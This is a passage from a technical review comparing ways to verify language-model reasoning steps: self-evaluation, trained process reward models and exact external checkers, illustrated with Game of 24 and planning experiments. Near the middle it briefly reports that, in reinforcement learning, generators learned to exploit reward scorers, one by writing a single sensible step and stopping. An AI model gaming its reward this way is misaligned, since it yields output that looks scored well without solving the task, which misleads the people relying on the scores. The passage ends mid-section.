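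The search generated about 5,500 tokens per puzzle and cost $0.74, compared with 6,700 tokens and $0.47 for 100 chains of thought. A single chain takes about 67 tokens, so the search generates roughly 80 times as much text as one chain. The paper's appendix lists only 1,400 prompt tokens for the search, which looks like a misprint. GPT-4 then cost 3 cents per thousand prompt tokens and 6 cents per thousand generated tokens, so a cost of $0.74 implies about 13,700 prompt tokens, or 19,200 tokens in total. The same prices reproduce the other two costs in the appendix to within a cent.

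To find out where the errors came from, Yao and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 in one role at a time.

| | GPT-4 judges | GPT-3.5 judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 proposes | 74% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 proposes | 31% | 19% |

Using the weaker judge lowers the success rate by 10 to 12 points, while using the weaker generator lowers it by 43 to 45. Yao and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is proposing good steps. This supports self-evaluation, since a cheaper model can do the judging at a modest loss, but it also means that the 74% is partly due to GPT-4's proposals. None of the four runs picks states at random, so the experiment doesn't show how much the judging contributes. Judging can be harmful if the model is weak enough. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, search with a prompted Llama2-7B judge did worse than no search at all.

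Mistaken judgements did more visible damage in small crosswords, where the program abandoned any board on which GPT-4 judged a remaining clue impossible to fill. GPT-4 sometimes rejected correct words that it did not recognise, such as "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum". Without this pruning, the search reached the correct board in 4 of 20 games, three of which the pruned search could not solve within 100 steps. Pruning still helped overall. The search returned a correct board in four games with pruning but only one without it, because the unpruned search failed to select the other three correct boards it had reached.

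### Token probabilities, votes and critiques

A label discards information. Before a language model writes a word, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a program with access to these probabilities can use them directly. Asked whether 4, 4 and 10 can make 24, a model might give "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2. The score is then

P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)) = 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75

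This takes only one token of output and gives a finer scale than three labels. However, a model that answers immediately can't try out combinations first, so the method may work better after some written reasoning. The scores can also cluster at one end of the scale. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* that a score of this type for robot videos rose to 1.0 almost immediately, so it could no longer distinguish good progress from an attempt that later failed.

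In *voting*, the model sees all the candidates together and names the most promising one, instead of scoring each one separately. The program repeats the prompt and counts the votes. *Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm* (2025) shows this in code. Yao and colleagues used five votes to choose among writing plans and then among finished passages, because comparing two passages is easier than rating the coherence of one on its own. In 100 pairs, human readers preferred the resulting passage 41 times and the chain-of-thought passage 21 times. The drawbacks for search are that a vote always has a winner, even if every candidate is a dead end, and that vote counts from different sets of candidates are not comparable.

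A *written critique* describes what is wrong instead of giving a score, and the model then revises its answer. On the writing task, revision worked about as well as search. It raised the coherence score of direct answers from 6.19 to 7.67 out of 10, compared with 7.56 for Tree of Thoughts. On the Game of 24, its success rate was only 27%, even though the program stopped the revisions as soon as an answer was correct. Revision probably helps less with arithmetic puzzles because a failed attempt at 24 is rarely a small edit away from a solution. Sharon classifies such methods as *iterative repair* because they start from a complete solution instead of building one step by step.

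### Caterpillar of Thoughts: a better search with the same judge

Tree of Thoughts applies the same effort to every level of the tree, even when one state is obviously promising. The optimal search that Azarmehr and colleagues described in March 2026 instead keeps a new state only if its O(x), the expected number of steps still needed, is lower than the current state's.

The visited states form a single path with discarded states branching off it, a shape called a caterpillar. The search never needs to go back further than the current state, because that is always the best one seen so far. Azarmehr and colleagues prove that no other strategy reaches the target in fewer steps on average.

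The proof assumes exact values of O, but the paper also analyzes inexact estimates. If each estimate is the true value plus independent random noise, the search can average repeated estimates, and its total computation still grows only polynomially with O. If an adversary chooses the errors, any search can need exponentially many steps, even when the estimates are within a small percentage of the true values. Language models probably fall between these cases. Averaging repeated judgments reduces the errors that vary from sample to sample, but a model that has never learned the word "agend" is likely to reject it every time.

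To tolerate such errors, Azarmehr and colleagues tested a variant that prompts GPT-4 to estimate how likely a partial solution is to lead to a correct answer, and uses the result as a rough estimate of O. The program then picks a state to expand from all those seen so far, with probability proportional to exp(−estimate of O), so it usually picks a promising state but can recover from a bad early judgement. GPT-4 proposes several next steps at once, as in Tree of Thoughts, and the program stops if one of them completes a valid solution. The variant has no optimality proof, and its trees can branch.

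On the same 100 puzzles, the method solved 81% using about 15,300 tokens per puzzle with a limit of 15 expansions, and 78% using 14,200 tokens with a limit of 10. Azarmehr and colleagues compare this with 74% and 19,200 tokens for Tree of Thoughts. That token count matches the total implied by the original cost.

The higher success rate is weaker evidence than the lower token use. Each puzzle got two runs and counted as solved if either succeeded. If the two runs were independent, a single run would have solved between 56% and 81% of the puzzles, depending on how much the puzzles differed in difficulty. The seven-point lead is also not much larger than the gap between the original Tree of Thoughts result and its rerun.

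On crosswords, the new search solved 3 of 20 games and used 9% fewer tokens than a version of Tree of Thoughts cut off after 20 steps, which solved 1. Both experiments suggest that a model's rough estimates can be more useful in a more flexible search. They do not test whether newer models judge steps better, because the Game of 24 comparison used GPT-4 throughout.

### LLM-as-a-Verifier: finer scores without training

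Kwok and colleagues address that question more directly in work from July 2026. They use the probabilities of a whole range of grades instead of a single "Yes". The prompt contains a task, a criterion and two attempts, and the model analyses both and grades each on a 20-point scale. The program ignores the grade that the model writes and computes the average grade from the probabilities:

R = (1 / CK) × sum over c, k and g of p(v_g | x, c, τ) × φ(v_g)

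Here x is the task, τ is the attempt, v_g is a possible grade and φ(v_g) is its numerical value. The outer sums average over C criteria and K repeated evaluations. For programming agents, the three criteria are whether the attempt meets the specification, the output has the right form and the logs are free of errors.

Suppose a model grades two attempts out of 5. For the first, it assigns a 95% probability to a 5 and 5% to a 4. For the second, it assigns 55% to a 5 and 45% to a 4. A judge that reports only the most likely grade gives both attempts a 5, but their probability-weighted average grades are 4.95 and 4.55.

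Such ties are common. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, an ordinary judge tied on 26.7% of pairs of correct and failed attempts. Averaging 16 evaluations reduced this to 5.5%. The probability-based score had no ties, and with one evaluation it was about as accurate as the ordinary judge with 16. Its pairwise accuracy rose from 74.7% with one evaluation to 77.5% with 16, and using all three criteria raised it to 78.3%.

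In one example, over 100 evaluations of the same pair of attempts, an ordinary five-point judge preferred the correct one 12 times and tied 88 times. The 20-point average preferred the correct one 77 times and the failed one 23 times. If the ordinary judge broke its ties by tossing a coin, it would be right about 56 times, so the finer score adds roughly 21 correct choices rather than the 65 suggested by the raw counts. Many of the ties had hidden a weak preference for the correct attempt, and some a preference for the failed one.

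The method also helps agents choose individual steps. When an agent generated nine possible actions at each step and took the one with the best score, its success rate rose from 48.7% to 55.7% on TauBench, another test of agents, and from 49.8% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench. Kwok and colleagues also compared the method with simpler judging on finished solutions to software repair tasks (SWE-Bench Lite) and competition mathematics problems (AIME and HMMT).

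| How the final answer was chosen | SWE-Bench Lite | AIME | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 23.5% | 71.5% | 52.0% |
| Ordinary judge, one solution at a time | 29.7% | 83.3% | 63.5% |
| Earlier method that compares pairs | 31.0% | 86.0% | 73.3% |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier | 33.0% | 90.0% | 73.3% |

Most of the improvement over no selection comes from using any judge. The finer score adds 3 to 10 points over the ordinary judge but uses twice as many evaluations. It uses a third fewer evaluations than the earlier pairwise method and does at least as well on all three sets.

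The strongest result for the wider argument comes from robotics, where trained evaluators already existed. Given two videos of a robot attempting the same task, the method identified the one with more progress 87.4% of the time using Qwen 3.6, a general model with 35 billion parameters. RoboReward-8B, which was trained on about 45,000 robot episodes, was correct 81.4% of the time. Qwen 3.6 was correct only 70.8% of the time when used as an ordinary judge that gives discrete grades, so an experiment using only such grades would have favoured training. However, Qwen 3.6 is much larger than RoboReward-8B, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

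Some evidence also supports the claim that better models make better judges. Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write an analysis of each pair, then gave it to the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose available token probabilities allow fine-grained scores. With one evaluation, this combination reached 80.1% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number grades.

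Two results should temper this case. In the main Terminal-Bench test, using the judge to choose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%, a little over a third of the gain from a perfect choice, which would have reached 92.1%. Models do misjudge proposed answers, which is a large part of the case for exact checkers. The judge's scores also tend to rise as an attempt gets longer, even if it is failing, with a rank correlation between step number and score of 0.85 for successful attempts and 0.77 for failed ones. Some of the apparent judgement of progress may therefore be a response to length, which would matter for a search that compares unfinished solutions at different depths.

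### Training on the model's own judgements

Prompting a large model at every step takes a lot of compute, which training a dedicated scorer to reproduce the model's judgements can reduce. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues do this without human labels or final answers in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (May 2026). Their scorer is a process reward model (PRM) that learns to locate the first error in a solution.

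Their method starts with a prompted judge, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. To test whether the first error is at step j, they write a "+" after each earlier step and a "−" after step j, and look up the probabilities that the judge gives to those marks. The score for position j is

S(j) = log p⁻(j) + sum over t < j of log p⁺(t)

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of the two marks and add up to 1. Suppose a solution has three steps, and the judge gives "+" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. An error at step 3 then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. The alternatives are 0.1 for step 1, 0.18 for step 2 and 0.216 for no error, so step 3 is the best guess.

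Used this way, the judge sees one solution at a time. Gadetsky and colleagues instead put about 13 marked solutions in a row, so that the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones, and average the scores. They then train a copy of the same model, with a small added network, to choose error positions that maximise

expected joint score + γ × average entropy of the scorer's predictions

Entropy is high when a prediction spreads its probability over several positions. When entropy had too little weight, the scorer put nearly all its probability on one position early in training and stopped trying alternatives.

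The objective can give a high joint score regardless of where the errors are. If every solution in the row is marked the same way, such as with an error at the first step, the judge picks up the pattern from the earlier examples and assigns a high probability to the next repetition. To counter this, Gadetsky and colleagues add a penalty when more than about three quarters of the predictions are "error at the first step" or "no error".

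On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a mathematical solution, the trained scorer beat the judge it had learned from. F1, which here combines accuracy on flawed and correct solutions, rose from 49.8 to 58.3 on grade-school problems and from 26.6 to 39.8 on the hardest set. Since both used the same underlying model, the improvement comes from training on joint judgements. But the scorer found the first error in only 34% of the flawed solutions in the hardest set.

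When used to choose among eight solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the scorer reached an average accuracy of 60.1% on three sets of mathematics problems. Nine PRMs trained with some form of supervision scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. This result is only weak evidence for the scorer, because the test hardly separates good scorers from mediocre ones. Evaluators with very different training all scored within a point of each other, well below the 69.1% that a perfect choice would give.

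The result was clearer in reinforcement learning, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved about 4 points more with the unsupervised scorer's rewards than with rewards for correct final answers. With the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on a comparable supervised scorer's rewards collapsed within 50 rounds, as the generator learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes. Training on the unsupervised scorer's rewards ran to the end. However, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B eventually learned to exploit the unsupervised scorer too, by writing a single sensible step and stopping.

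This method combines training with self-evaluation. Once trained, the scorer outputs a number for each step, as a trained value model does, and no longer needs the row of examples. But it learned what counts as an error entirely from a prompted model. Gadetsky and colleagues report that training took about 5.5 hours on eight processors, compared with 4.25 for the supervised version, so dropping the labels adds little computation.

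A value model trained on final answers can learn that a plausible-looking step usually leads to failure, but a scorer trained on a language model's judgments has no outside signal to correct that model's mistakes. The scorer also learns whatever criterion the judge was given. Gadetsky and colleagues ask the judge whether each step is mathematically correct, so 4 + 9 = 13 should get a "+" whether or not it helps solve the problem.

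## The case for exact external verifiers

A program that evaluates an arithmetic expression doesn't miss the errors that a language model misses. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, argue for using such a program as the checker wherever one exists. In their view, the gains that earlier papers credited to self-criticism come largely from letting a model guess many times and using a reliable checker to pick out a correct guess.

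For many problems, checking an answer is easier for an algorithm than finding one. Supporters of self-criticism often reason from this, but Stechly and colleagues doubt that it carries over to language models. If a model mostly retrieves text that resembles its training data, it isn't running a checking procedure, so the difficulty of that procedure tells us little about how well the model will judge answers.

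### Self-criticism against an exact checker

Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 problems in each of four domains. For the Game of 24, they used the same puzzles as Yao and colleagues. Graph colouring requires connected points in a network to have different colours. Blocksworld asks for a plan to rearrange stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same kind of problem disguised by obscure names.

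In the self-criticism condition, GPT-4 proposed an answer and then checked it using a second prompt. If it found fault, the next prompt contained all the earlier answers and criticisms. The loop ended when GPT-4 accepted an answer or after 15 rounds.

Stechly and colleagues then replaced GPT-4 as the checker with an exact program for each domain, and varied how much the program's feedback revealed. The least informative feedback said only that the answer was wrong. Another kind gave the first error, such as an expression's actual value, and a third listed every error. Finally, they dropped the feedback and the history, and repeated the original prompt until the program accepted an answer or they reached the limit on guesses.

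| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-4 checks itself | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Exact checker, reports only "wrong" | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Exact checker, gives first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Exact checker, gives all errors | n/a | 34% | 83% | 6% |
| Exact checker, up to 15 repeats of the prompt | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
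| Exact checker, up to 25 repeats of the prompt | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |
| Most common of 15 answers | 6% | 14% | 42% | 4% |

With 100 problems per domain, the fall from 5% to 3% in the Game of 24 could easily be chance, but the fall from 16% to 2% in graph colouring is unlikely to be. The exact checker helped in every domain, though in three of them the content of its feedback made little difference. Repeating the prompt also takes far fewer tokens per round than adding feedback, because the prompt doesn't grow with each failure, so it is fair to compare 25 guesses without feedback to 15 rounds with it.

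Blocksworld fits the argument less well. Self-criticism raised the success rate there by 15 points, and naming the first error raised it from 60% to 87%, well above the 72% from 25 plain guesses. Stechly and colleagues describe the differences between feedback levels as very small, which is true only of the other domains.

### Which wrong expressions GPT-4 accepts

In an appendix, Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 purely as a checker. For each of 1,000 Game of 24 puzzles, they prepared a correct expression, one with a single wrong operation, one with a single wrong number and a random one. They added 100 expressions that GPT-4 had written. GPT-4 had to work out each expression's value and then say whether the expression was a correct solution.

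| Expression | Value correct | Verdict correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 81.6% | 79.1% |
| One operation wrong | 47.5% | 92.1% |
| One number wrong | 52.2% | 82.9% |
| Random | 48.8% | 95.5% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 55% | 71% |

Overall, GPT-4 accepted 10.4% of the wrong expressions (320 of 3,071) and rejected 20.7% of the correct ones (213 of 1,029). Its verdicts on wrong expressions are more accurate than its arithmetic, because it can miscalculate a wrong expression and still correctly reject it, as long as the value it gets is not 24.

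The overall false acceptance rate understates the problem in the self-criticism loop, where GPT-4 judges only its own work. Subtracting the other rows from the totals shows that 71 of GPT-4's 100 expressions were wrong and that it accepted 25 of those, or 35%. It accepted about 10% of the artificial errors. One plausible explanation is that a model tends to repeat, while checking, the mistakes it made while writing.

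When correct answers are rare, a false-acceptance rate of 35% means that most accepted answers are wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 guesses are correct, which matches the 5% success rate for single answers. At the rates for its own expressions, GPT-4 would accept about 43 of the correct guesses and 334 of the wrong ones, so only one accepted answer in nine would be right. Stechly and colleagues put more weight on false rejections, which makes sense for graph colouring, where GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. In the Game of 24, false acceptances probably matter more, because each one ends the loop with a wrong answer.

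GPT-4 checked expressions much more accurately when the prompt told it to reason step by step before giving a verdict. It then accepted only 6 of the 3,071 wrong expressions and rejected 44 of the 1,029 correct ones. With this prompt, the self-criticism loop solved 32% of the puzzles instead of 3%, compared with 38% for an exact checker. The prompt used 17 times as many output tokens and more than doubled the cost of checking. The collapse in the Game of 24 therefore happened largely because GPT-4 gave verdicts without reasoning first. Graph colouring is better evidence against self-criticism, because the loop solved none of those problems even with the longer prompt.

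In Tree of Thoughts, GPT-4 judges unfinished states and an ordinary search program combines the steps, so the results above don't test it directly. Stechly and colleagues therefore compared it separately with direct guessing at roughly equal cost. They estimated that one Tree of Thoughts search costs as much as 150 chains of thought, so they had GPT-4 make 150 direct guesses per puzzle and used the exact checker to select an answer. This solved 70% of the puzzles, close to the 74% that Yao and colleagues reported for Tree of Thoughts.

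The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because Yao and colleagues solved only 33% of problems with the best of 100 direct answers, while Stechly and colleagues solved 42% with 25. The later experiment must have produced better guesses, perhaps because of a newer version of GPT-4, a different prompt or different sampling settings. Tree of Thoughts might have improved with the same change. Still, a search that uses most of its calls for model judgements should beat blind guessing by a wide margin to justify its complexity, and this comparison doesn't show such a margin.

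### What a sound verifier guarantees

A verifier is *sound* if every answer it accepts is correct, and *complete* if it accepts every correct answer. The Game of 24 checker is both. A system that returns only what a sound verifier accepts never gives a wrong answer, though it may not give an answer at all.

An exact verifier guarantees only that an answer meets the specification it checks. Asked to make 24 from 1, 1, 4 and 6, GPT-4 answered 6 ÷ (1 ÷ 4), which equals 24 but leaves out one of the 1s. A program that checked only whether the result was 24 would accept this answer. Stechly and colleagues' checker rejected it because it also compared the numbers used with the numbers given.

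Soundness says nothing about how often the system succeeds, which depends on the generator. If each guess is correct with probability p, independently of the others, k guesses include a correct one with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.05, this gives 54% for 15 guesses and 72% for 25. GPT-4's actual rates were 28% and 42%. The formula assumes that every puzzle is equally hard, but a few puzzles account for many of the correct guesses, and p is close to zero on others. If p is zero, more guesses don't help. Because the verifier makes no mistakes, every remaining failure in these experiments comes from the generator.

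Stronger generators still needed a check, at least at first. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, produced incoherent plans for most unsolvable problems. Pairing the model with a sound verifier blocks such plans. But rejecting them doesn't show that a problem is unsolvable, because there may be a correct plan that the model never proposed.

### A finished expression and an unfinished state

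Checking that (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) equals 24 takes three operations and a comparison. Deciding whether 10, 13 and 13 can still make 24 means trying up to 108 endings, since there are 18 possible next steps and up to 6 after each. The second task is a smaller puzzle of the same kind rather than a check, and answering it correctly every time means solving it.

An exact judge of states would make the language model unnecessary. A program could list the 36 possible first steps, check each with the judge until it found one that left the puzzle solvable, and repeat this with the 18 second steps and 6 final ones. It would reach a solution after at most 60 checks. Exact judging is fast enough with four numbers for experiments to use the exact solver as an upper bound, but no known exact method stays fast as the list of numbers grows.

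The argument for exact verifiers is therefore strongest for guess-and-check and weaker for search. A beam search can't use a final-answer checker to rank 4, 4, 10 above 10, 13, 13. However, a program can often rule out some bad states with little computation. In graph colouring, a partial colouring with two connected red points will fail however the rest is coloured, but one without conflicts may still be impossible to complete.

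### Tasks without a checker

The standard objection to relying on exact verifiers is that most real tasks don't have one. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) say it is unrealistic to assume that one is available for most planning tasks of interest. People plan holidays and schedule meetings in ordinary language, and nobody has written down every condition that makes such a plan acceptable.

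They also dispute the evidence against self-criticism. Their prompt gives the model the rules of the domain and tells it to check whether each action in the plan is allowed, describing the resulting situation after each one in turn. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, this raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate from 49.8% to 89.3% without an outside checker. On a harder set of delivery problems, the rate rose only from 18.9% to 32.8%. A majority vote over five critiques brought the Blocksworld results close to those with an exact checker. The models date from October 2024. The smallest, Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, did not improve on Blocksworld.

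This agrees with the better results that GPT-4 got from step-by-step checking in the Game of 24. A capable model can apply explicit rules fairly reliably when the prompt makes it apply them one at a time. But Blocksworld has an exact checker because its rules are explicit, so success there doesn't show that self-criticism works for holiday plans.

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposes a system in which a language model suggests plans and external critics check them, with formal guarantees "where possible". Stechly and colleagues expect practical applications to use several partial critics, each testing what it can, and to treat their agreement as verification. This would catch many errors, but it would not be sound, because a mistake that none of the critics tests for would still get through.

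### Checking a reasoning model while it works

*interwhen* (2026), a system co-authored by Kambhampati, addresses two of these difficulties by checking a reasoning model before the model finishes and by generating checkers for tasks that have none.

Reasoning models write thousands of words before they answer, full of false starts and reversals, so a program can't easily tell which statements to check. The system's solution is to copy the model's state at intervals and ask the copy for a summary. In the Game of 24 it works as follows:

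1. After every 40 paragraph breaks, the system makes a copy of the run, ends the copy's reasoning and prompts it to complete a sentence giving the expression it has found so far. This takes about 20 tokens.
2. A short Python program checks whether the expression is a correct solution. Meanwhile the original run continues.
3. If the expression is wrong, the system deletes whatever the original has written since the copy was made. It inserts a note into the reasoning that the expression fails and that a different combination is needed.
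4. If the expression is correct, the inserted note reports that too, and the model gives its answer.
5. The program also checks the final answer. After five failed corrections the system returns "No solution".

The program checks only complete candidate expressions, not whether 10, 13, 13 is a dead end. The "intermediate" check in this puzzle is therefore a final-answer check that runs early.

The main experiment used a reasoning version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters. Token use is relative to a single ordinary run.

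| Method | Puzzles solved | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 95.0% | 100% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 95.0% | 937% |
| Up to four runs, model criticises each answer | 96.1% | 116% |
| Best of four runs, model chooses | 97.4% | 400% |
| *interwhen*, one run | 97.2% | 62% |
| Up to four runs, exact check of final answers only | 99.5% | 106% |
| *interwhen*, up to four runs | 99.5% | 69% |

The two 99.5% results are the most informative because they use the same checker. Checking during the reasoning solved no more puzzles than checking at the end, which supports the view of Stechly and colleagues that guesses and a sound check account for most of the improvement. Checking during the reasoning used about a third fewer tokens, but much of that reduction may come from stopping sooner. A variant with no correctness check, which ended the reasoning once the same expression had come up several times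 in a row, used 32% fewer tokens than an ordinary run and solved 95.5% of the puzzles.

Early checking helped more when the final answer reveals little about the reasoning. In maze questions, the answer might be just the number of right turns, while a program can check every move along the way. On these questions, *interwhen* reached 97.9% with up to four runs, compared with 88.8% when the same verifiers checked only final answers.

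All of this depends on the copy reporting the original's reasoning accurately. A sound program can still reject a good line of reasoning if it receives the wrong expression. In the mazes, 5 of about 12,000 extracted states were wrong. The paper also works out how much error the method can tolerate, using a model in which a correct line of reasoning goes wrong at each step with probability δ and a faulty one recovers unaided with probability γ. In the long run, the share of time that the reasoning is correct is

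γ / (γ + δ)

With checking, let a be the probability that correct reasoning stays correct and b the probability that faulty reasoning recovers. The share becomes

b / (b + 1 − a)

If δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, unaided reasoning is correct a third of the time. If the checker catches 80% of faults and its feedback repairs half of those, b is 0.41. Without false alarms, a stays at 0.9 and the share of time the reasoning is correct rises to 80%. If the checker also flags 30% of correct steps and half of these false alarms derail the reasoning, a falls to 0.78 and the share to 65%, still nearly double the unaided figure. This calculation assumes that the probabilities stay constant during a run, so it is a guide to which errors matter, not a forecast.

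For tasks without a checker, *interwhen* uses a leading language model to turn a written policy, such as a telecom company's customer service rules, into checking code. In one version, the model also writes a formal specification and a machine-checked proof that the code matches it. A person then only has to compare the specification with the policy. For the telecom policy's 20 rules, this comparison found no mismatches, and generating the verifiers cost about $2.

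Proving that code matches a specification does not fix a specification that is missing a rule. On a benchmark of telecom support tasks, Qwen3 succeeded 32.2% of the time alone and 42.1% with verifiers built from the written policy. The rate rose to 71.1% after the researchers studied ten training tasks and added rules that the policy had left out or misstated. For example, the policy allowed customers to add at most 2 GB of data, but the benchmark required exactly 2 GB. A further check that the agent had done everything the customer asked for raised the rate to 87.7%.

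The paper lists this as its main limitation, though in different terms. It calls a set of verifiers complete when they catch every violation. Under the definition above, a missed violation is a failure of soundness, because a sound verifier accepts only correct answers.

### When a cheap score is enough

Even where a reliable check exists, running it on every step may take too much time or money, since an expert may have to read a proof or a laboratory may have to run an experiment. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) work out when to rely on an easily computed score and when to run the reliable check.

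Their rule has two thresholds. The system accepts a candidate whose cheap score is above the upper one, rejects a candidate below the lower one, and runs the reliable check on anything in between. To see why this is optimal, let w be the cheap score and assume that it is *calibrated*, meaning that candidates with a score of 0.7 are correct 70% of the time. Set the cost of a reliable check at 1, the cost of accepting a wrong candidate at A and the cost of rejecting a correct one at B. The expected costs are

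- accept: A × (1 − w)
- reject: B × w
- check: 1

Expected loss is lowest when we accept if w is above 1 − 1/A, reject if it is below 1/B, and check otherwise, provided the first threshold is higher than the second. With A = 10 and B = 5, the thresholds are 0.9 and 0.2. At a score of 0.6, accepting has an expected loss of 4 and rejecting 3, so checking is better, with a loss of 1. At 0.95, accepting has an expected loss of only 0.5.

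To be useful, an evaluator's scores must be *sharp* as well as calibrated. Many must be near 0 or 1, because only those scores let the system skip the reliable check. If 30% of candidates are correct, an evaluator that scores every candidate 0.3 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't distinguish correct candidates from incorrect ones.

Real scores are rarely calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues also give an algorithm that adjusts the thresholds as it runs. The user sets two targets, α for the share of wrong candidates that the system may accept and β for the share of correct ones that it may reject. Whenever the reliable check finds a candidate wrong, the algorithm moves the acceptance threshold. With α = 0.1, the threshold rises by 0.9 units if the candidate's score was above it and falls by 0.1 units if not. These movements balance when one wrong candidate in ten scores above the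 threshold. The algorithm adjusts the rejection threshold by the same logic, using correct candidates.

If the algorithm ran the reliable check only on uncertain cases, it would never detect its mistakes on the rest. It therefore also checks a random sample of the candidates that it would otherwise accept or reject outright. If it checks one in ten of these, each check moves the threshold ten times as far, to compensate for the nine that it skipped.

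Kiyani and colleagues prove that both error rates stay within a margin of their targets, whatever the quality of the cheap score and whatever order the problems come in. With probability at least 1 − d, the margin for N wrong candidates is at most

(1 + 2η/q) / (ηN) + √(2 log(4/d) / (Nq)) + log(4/d) / (3Nq)

where η is the size of the threshold adjustments and q is the lowest audit rate. The same formula covers false rejections, with N counting correct candidates. The margin shrinks slowly. With η = 0.05, q = 0.1 and d = 0.05, it is about 0.35 after 1,000 wrong candidates, which makes a target of 0.05 nearly meaningless, and 0.03 after 100,000. In practice the algorithm did much better than the bound. With both targets at 0.05, the observed error rates were between 0.043 and 0.054.

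One experiment checked individual steps in 4-by-4 Sudoku. GPT-4o mini proposed one digit at a time, DeepSeek-Chat scored each proposal, and an exact verifier compared each proposal with the puzzle's unique solution. This exact check of unfinished grids was possible only because the experimenters already had the solutions.

| Method | Puzzles solved | Reliable checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap score only | 33.6% | 0 |
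| Both targets at 0.10 | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Both targets at 0.01 | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Reliable check on every proposal | 44.2% | 5.32 |

The rule kept nearly all of the benefit with 46% fewer reliable checks. Even perfect checking of every digit left more than half of the puzzles unsolved, which is another case where the generator limits performance. The savings were smaller on the hardest MATH problems because the low-compute scores separated right from wrong less clearly, and more of them fell between the thresholds. The system solved 60% of these problems with 2 reliable checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8.

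The target α limits the share of wrong candidates that the rule accepts, so a large share of the accepted candidates can still be wrong when few candidates are correct. If 50 of 1,000 candidates are correct, a target of 0.05 allows 47 wrong acceptances, nearly as many as the 50 correct candidates. The guarantee is also an average over everything the system sees. Because the rule uses only the score, it could meet its target overall while accepting most of the wrong steps on one unusual kind of problem.

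## Should a step be scored for correctness or for its chance of success?

When no exact checker can score unfinished solutions, a trained evaluator has to learn from labelled steps. Researchers disagree about how to label them, with some marking whether a step is correct and others marking how likely it is to lead to the right answer.

The opening 4 + 9 = 13 is correct but unlikely to lead to 24. A wrong step can also leave a quite good chance of success, since a model may write 13 − 9 = 5, correct the error two lines later and still reach 24.

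*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines a step as wrong if its conclusion is false or doesn't follow from what came before. Later steps inherit the error, so it is unclear whether any of them is right on its own. The paper therefore labels whole prefixes, marking them correct up to the first error and incorrect from then on. A process reward model (PRM) trained on these labels learns to find the first error. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also calls its evaluator a PRM but trains it as a value model. Gadetsky and colleagues note that the literature uses the name in both senses.

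The main argument for scoring correctness is that it doesn't depend on which generator continues the solution. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, call correctness an intrinsic property of the reasoning, whereas the chance of success changes with the generator. This is a good reason to prefer correctness when checking a proof, but a weaker one in a search, where a particular generator has to finish the partial solutions the evaluator keeps.

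### Three evaluators trained on the same solutions

Yu and colleagues tested the two kinds of label directly. They trained three evaluators from the same Llama2-7B generator, using the same sampled solutions and training settings, and changed only the labels. For the Game of 24, these were:

- **OVM:** every step gets the outcome of the finished solution.
- **PRM:** a step gets 1 if the arithmetic is right and it uses only available numbers, each once.
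- **PRM-O:** a step gets 1 only if it also belongs to a correct solution, which a program checks against a full list.

PRM-O's labels in effect mark whether the puzzle can still be solved, since 4 + 9 gets a negative label and 13 − 9 a positive one regardless of how the attempt ends. The table gives the share of puzzles solved with 20 sampled paths. When all 20 are kept, the evaluator only re-ranks finished solutions.

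| Paths kept at each step | OVM | PRM | PRM-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 65.3% | 60.3% | 61.7% |
| 10 | 72.3% | 53.3% | 68.7% |
| 5 | 78.0% | 27.7% | 73.3% |
| 4 | 78.7% | 24.0% | 77.7% |
| 2 | 76.0% | 9.7% | 78.7% |
| 1 | 76.7% | 6.0% | 72.7% |

The search solved fewer puzzles the more it relied on the PRM to discard paths. When it kept only one path, it solved 6.0% of puzzles, fewer than the 8.8% expected from picking one of the generator's unguided samples at random. Perhaps the PRM gave its highest scores to the easiest arithmetic, and how easy a step is has little to do with whether it leads to 24.

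The same PRM was nearly as good as the others at re-ranking. The sampled solutions average four steps, although the puzzle needs only three operations, so the last step is presumably the final expression. An expression that doesn't equal 24 is wrong, so this step is correct exactly when the solution succeeds.

PRM-O needed fewer passes through the training data than OVM to guide the search well, though OVM eventually caught up. PRM-O probably learned faster because its step labels are exact, whereas OVM first has to average out the noise in its copied labels.

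On GSM8K's word problems, the choice of labels hardly mattered. Yu and colleagues measured the share of candidates in the last round of the search that had the right answer:

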